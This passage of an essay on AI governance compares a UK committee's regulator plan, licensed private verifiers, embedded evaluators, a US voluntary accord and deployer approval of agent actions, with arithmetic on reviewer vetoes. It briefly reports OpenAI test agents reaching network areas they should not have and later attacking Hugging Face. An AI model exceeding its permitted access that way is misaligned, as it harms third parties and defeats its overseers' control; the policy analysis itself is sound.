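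The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The table pairs each with the closest remedy in the Society for Computers & Law's summary.

| Gap | Remedy |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and risks | Ministers decide what risks society should accept, and answer to Parliament |
| No legal power to get access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems give independent evaluators meaningful access |
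| No independent check on developers' safety claims | A new regulator can require one |
| Weak controls on training, testing and internal use | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| No compulsory safety evidence before release | Developers must substantiate their safety claims |
| No duty to report incidents and near misses | Reporting becomes compulsory |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | The regulator can delay or prohibit a release, or suspend a service |
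| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Countries cooperate on high-risk releases |
| Unclear liability and redress | The law clarifies who is responsible along the supply chain |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Staff get protected channels for raising concerns |

Under this plan, ministers would set the limits, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Before releasing a high-risk model, a developer would have to show that the model stayed within the limits and let independent evaluators check. The developer would have to do this again if the model's abilities, safeguards or uses later changed in an important way. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session.

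The best argument for a public authority is that developers do not bear most of the harm they might cause. In the earlier example, a developer and a regulator accepted the same test results but disagreed about restricting the system, because the regulator counted much more of the harm. Somebody has to decide whose losses count, and MPs have a better claim to do that than a company's board.

Several of the remedies work only in combination. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue although its agents were already reaching parts of the network they should not have. A regulator with the power to pause testing would have needed to know about the alert to use that power. A duty to report near misses might have helped, but only with a short deadline. A 15-day limit like California's would have let OpenAI wait until 12 July, a day after its agents began attacking Hugging Face. A 72-hour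 limit like New York's would have given a regulator eleven days to act before the attacks began.

The main objection to a British regulator is that it would have little power over the most important AI companies. The committee acknowledges that firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. It is particularly concerned about Chinese open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control after release. A British regulator could stop a company from selling a service in Britain, but it could not stop a training run in California or recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

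The committee therefore also wants countries to consider a treaty, but it does not want ministers to delay British safeguards while they negotiate one. Treaties can be slow. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. They also describe a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators limited the legal obligations in the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without Senate approval. An AI treaty that the United States and China would both sign might have to be similarly weak.

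A select committee cannot make law, so much depends on the government. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that he wanted international agreement on four "guardrails". Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that its report had set out many of the same principles. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and "step in", and independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The guardrails do not specify who would step in. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, so for now they can refuse that help. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

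### Should the authority answer to ministers?

Relins and Birks, whose doubts about general-purpose AI in policing were discussed earlier, also want a public body with the power to refuse uses of these models. It would decide which uses police forces may adopt and on what conditions, and it would have enough technical staff to build up the evidence itself.

Relins and Birks disagree with the Commons committee, which wants politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable. They want the body to be independent of government as well as of vendors and police forces, because ministers have promised savings from AI and would find it awkward to hear that a tool was unfit. They think that without "an actor with the standing to say no", officials will use safety reviews to justify decisions they have already made for other reasons.

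Both concerns are reasonable, and a law could largely meet both. Ministers could set a general limit in public and in advance, and an independent regulator could then apply it to each product without asking them. A minister who wanted to help a favoured company would have to change the limit for everyone. In the Fable 5 order, by contrast, a minister decided a single case within about a day. Any arrangement should meet the committee's own test, which is that companies, citizens and MPs can all find out who chose the limits, which evidence they relied on, how to challenge the result, and who will step in if a developer exceeds the limits.

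Deciding how long an approval should last is harder. Relins and Birks argue that an approval for one version of a model "says nothing about its successors". That is too strong, since a small update usually leaves most of a model's behaviour unchanged, and earlier results are still some guide. If the body followed their argument and needed three months for each review, it could never finish reviewing a model that changed every month. The committee would require a new assessment only after a "material" change, which is more practical, but someone must decide what is material. If the developer decides, the regulator may never hear about an important change.

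Critics also doubt that one body could know enough about every sector. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* called in September for a single AI regulator. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, reply that such a regulator risks treating every sector alike and might not understand how differently hospitals and law firms use AI. They work for a law firm that advises businesses, but their point is sound. It applies less to the Commons committee's regulator, which would concentrate on designated high-risk systems.

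Concentrating power also makes mistakes more damaging. Cihon and colleagues studied international bodies, but some of their reasoning also applies to national ones. A central institution gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, everything it covers fails with it. Fragmented arrangements can go wrong too. For example, countries used the ozone treaty to promote refrigerants that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central body could be better or worse than many scattered ones, depending on how well it is designed. They suggest sunset clauses and regular renegotiation so that a poor design does not become permanent. Relins and Birks add that the body should publish its methods and findings in enough detail for outsiders to challenge them, since otherwise nobody else could judge its work.

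### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required results, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident, and license private companies to work out how to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these companies, follow its rules and submit to its inspections. The government would monitor the private regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

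The main appeal of private verifiers is skill. They can offer salaries closer to those at AI companies, which the EU's AI Office cannot. They also have more reason to experiment than a government agency does, because they can earn more by inventing a cheaper or more accurate test. Developers pay for the service, so taxpayers cover only the cost of licensing and supervision.

California has enacted two bills on certifying and auditing AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. As drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have had a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Legislators often rewrite liability clauses before a final vote, so the drafts are a better guide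 to what the sponsors wanted than to the defence a certified developer now has.

Such a defence can make a developer more willing to take risks. The developer in the earlier example expects to pay 1 billion if its system causes an accident and can restrict the system for 50 million, so it gains from restricting the system only when the chance of an accident exceeds 5%. If a certificate would let it win half of the resulting lawsuits, it would expect to pay 500 million, and the threshold would rise to 10%. The defence is acceptable only if the verifier's work lowers the danger by more than the developer's reduced caution raises it.

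The strength of the defence matters too. Complete immunity would leave an injured person without compensation, even if the certificate was a mistake. Under a weaker version, a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proves otherwise. That person would probably need the verifier's files to do so, so a law that grants the presumption should also give the court access to them.

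Illinois requires an outside audit every year. An auditor can compare twelve months of decisions with the written policy, so an annual audit is a good way to find out whether a company followed its own procedures. It works poorly for deciding whether a particular model should go on sale, because a company could release and withdraw the model between audits.

The most serious objection to private verifiers is that developers choose them. If one verifier denies certificates to one applicant in five and another to only one in fifty, a developer in a hurry will go to the second. The strict verifier then loses customers until it relaxes its standards or closes. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with the highest rating later defaulted.

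Good experimental evidence exists on how to reduce this problem, though it comes from factories. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants hired their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figure was above it. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat a sample of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

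A state could run AI audits in the same way, but verifiers that get their customers by lottery would have less reason to invent better tests. Hadfield and Clark rely on competition for customers to produce those tests. The state could restore some of that incentive by giving more work to verifiers whose results held up on rechecking, but a model is much harder to recheck than a chimney. A second inspector can measure the same smoke, while it may take years for anyone to find out that a certified model was dangerous. Rechecks would have to use faults that the government had planted itself, or repeat a few of the verifier's tests.

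This also weakens the argument from skill, because a government that cannot judge a developer's tests will have trouble judging a verifier's. But supervising five verifiers and repeating a sample of their work takes fewer experts than testing every model, so a small agency could still get more done by using verifiers.

### Developers who let outsiders watch

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to unreleased models and staff. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting some, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, ANI reported. Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI should run into 2027, so nobody could yet judge the results in December.

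The best argument for this arrangement is that it gives outsiders evidence now, without waiting for legislation. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had to work from published documents, whereas an evaluator inside the company can ask questions. Developers are also likely to share more information with people they have invited than with a regulator that might fine them.

However, an embedded evaluator cannot stop the developer, which decides whom to admit, for how long, and what happens after a bad finding. Evaluators who want to be invited back will also feel the pressure that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack felt when they drafted their report. Amodei does not seem to think voluntary access is enough. In a November essay, he proposed principles for legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK.

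In a related arrangement, on 29 September President Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. The vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

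The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives these dates:

| By | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from using other systems in unexpected ways |
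| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors are due a month before the standards, so they could start work without an agreed measure of success. That may do little harm if they help write the standards, but they would then be auditing their own work. Each company also hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat used to do, and the published milestones include no duty to make the auditor's findings public.

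A company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty. The accord may still have some force, because a company that falsely claimed to comply could face a case for deceiving its customers. A board committee that has read a bad audit will also find it harder to claim ignorance later. But the accord leaves the decision to release with the developer.

### The deployer and the single action

The proposals so far are mostly about whether a model should reach the market. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, considers what happens afterwards, when an AI agent in a bank or a hospital is about to take an important action. He argues that the organisation using the agent should have the final say over such actions, because it knows the circumstances and is accountable for the result.

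Suppose a law firm's AI agent is about to send a case file to an outside forensic company. The law firm can find out whether it has approved the company, whether the address belongs to the company or to someone's private account, and whether the client agreed to the transfer. The model's developer cannot know these things, though it can train the model to be careful with confidential files.

Wang favours a method called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, which attaches a record to each important action. In the law firm, the software would first check whether the agent may send files outside the firm, then open a record of the transfer and note its assumptions, such as that the forensic company is on the approved list. A named partner would approve or refuse the transfer. Finally, the software would record what the agent sent. If the client complained a year later, the firm could show who had approved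 the transfer and on what grounds, even if it had since changed its AI supplier.

Wang compares this with giving the developer the final say, using six criteria. The developer does better on only one, the ability to see new dangers early. That result depends on which criteria he chose and on treating them as roughly equal. Someone worried about biological weapons might think seeing dangers early matters more than the other five criteria. Wang also works for a company and acknowledges that his paper is closer to this method than to its alternatives, which could bias him.

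Wang supports his case with government guidance. He finds that frameworks in Singapore, Japan and the United States put much of the responsibility on organisations that use AI, while the EU's approach leans towards holding developers responsible and Canada's falls in between. But a duty to supervise a system is different from a right to make the final decision about it. British law also leaves most of the responsibility with users, which the Joint Committee on Human Rights called a gap in protection. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. He takes this as a reason to give them more authority, but it is equally a reason to make developers tell them more.

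Wang deals fairly with the objection that deployers cannot see a model's hidden abilities. He accepts that developers or other bodies higher up the supply chain should decide whether to release a dangerous capability. Deployers would decide whether to allow a particular action, and both would have to agree if an action raised both kinds of risk. The deployer's authority would then not compete with that of the Commons committee's regulator. The regulator could approve the model, and the law firm could still stop the agent from sending the file.

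A more damaging objection is that the deployer often does not bear the worst of the harm. Wang calls the deployer the "consequence-bearer", which is right when a mistake costs a company money. But a patient suffers from a hospital's mistake, and Hugging Face suffered from a test that OpenAI was running for its own purposes. An organisation that counts only its own losses will approve actions that an outsider would want stopped, and a developer will release models too readily for the same reason.

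Approvals also take time. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and the software sends 5% of them to a person. At five minutes each, those 100 decisions would take more than eight hours. A busy manager would soon start approving them without reading, or raise the threshold for review so that fewer arrived. The agent would then have the final say in practice, even though the deployer still held it formally.

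### Vetoes and permissions

If a country adopted several of these proposals at once, the result would depend on how the different rights combine. Suppose five actors review a release: the developer's safety team, an embedded evaluator, a licensed verifier, a regulator and a large customer. Each wrongly objects to a safe release 10% of the time, their errors are independent, and any one of them can stop it. The chance that none of them objects is 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59%, so they would block a safe release 41% of the time.

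If it takes two objections to stop a release, the figure falls to 8%, because a single objection is no longer enough and the chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 33%.

Requiring more objections also lets more dangerous releases through. Suppose each reviewer objects to a dangerous release 70% of the time.

| Objections needed to stop a release | Safe releases they block | Dangerous releases they let through |
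|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 16% |

The best rule depends on the harm. Losing 41% of safe releases could be acceptable for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be absurd for a note-taking tool. An objection could also delay a release for two weeks of further tests instead of blocking it. A false alarm would then do much less harm, so a single objection could be enough.

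The opposite problem arises when any one developer can go ahead alone. Suppose five developers could each release a similar dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is again 41%, and with twenty developers it would be 88%. The developer that acts tends to be the one that has underestimated the danger most, a problem the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse.

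A regulator that caught 70% of these mistakes would reduce each developer's chance of a wrong release from 10% to 3%, and the chance of at least one wrong release among the five from 41% to 14%. If it had power over only three of them, that combined chance would be 26%. These figures roughly quantify the committee's worry about foreign developers. National rules help even when they miss some companies, but those companies account for most of the remaining risk.

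Letting developers choose their verifier creates the same problem within a single country. If each of five verifiers wrongly passes a dangerous model 10% of the time, a developer who can try all five has a 41% chance of getting the model certified. A simple rule would prevent most of this by requiring verifiers to report every refusal to the state and developers to address the reasons for a refusal before trying another verifier.

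### When everyone reads the same report

All of these figures are correct only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. In practice, most of them would read the developer's own test results. If a faulty test makes a safe model look dangerous, they may all object, which would block the release even under a rule requiring two objections. If the results don't reveal a danger, they may all miss it.

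Suppose that in 20% of dangerous cases the developer's report contains no sign of the danger, so nobody who relies on it objects. In the other 80%, each reviewer independently misses the danger one time in eight. Each reviewer still misses 30% of dangerous releases overall, as before (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.30). But the five reviewers together, any of whom can stop a release, now let through 20% of dangerous releases instead of 0.2%. Adding more reviewers who read the same report would make almost no difference. The regulators that accepted the 737 MAX had separate legal powers, but they relied on largely the same files.

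Shared evidence also affects permissions. If all five developers rely on one benchmark that wrongly clears the model 10% of the time, the chance of a dangerous release falls from 41% to 10%, but when one does happen, all five may release at once.

Now suppose one of the five reviewers runs its own tests instead of relying on the report, and these tests miss the danger 30% of the time for reasons unrelated to the report's flaws. A dangerous release then gets through only if the report does not reveal the danger and the separate tests miss it. The chance of that is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%. One independent tester removes more than two-thirds of the remaining risk, even though it is no more accurate than the others.

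Under the four proposals, that tester could be AISI (if it had a legal right of access), a verifier that the state assigns, an embedded evaluator who runs their own experiments, or a hospital that tries the system on its own patients' records. But two testers who use the same benchmark, or the same AI model to read their logs, may again miss the same things, so a regulator should ask how they got their results before counting them as two independent opinions.
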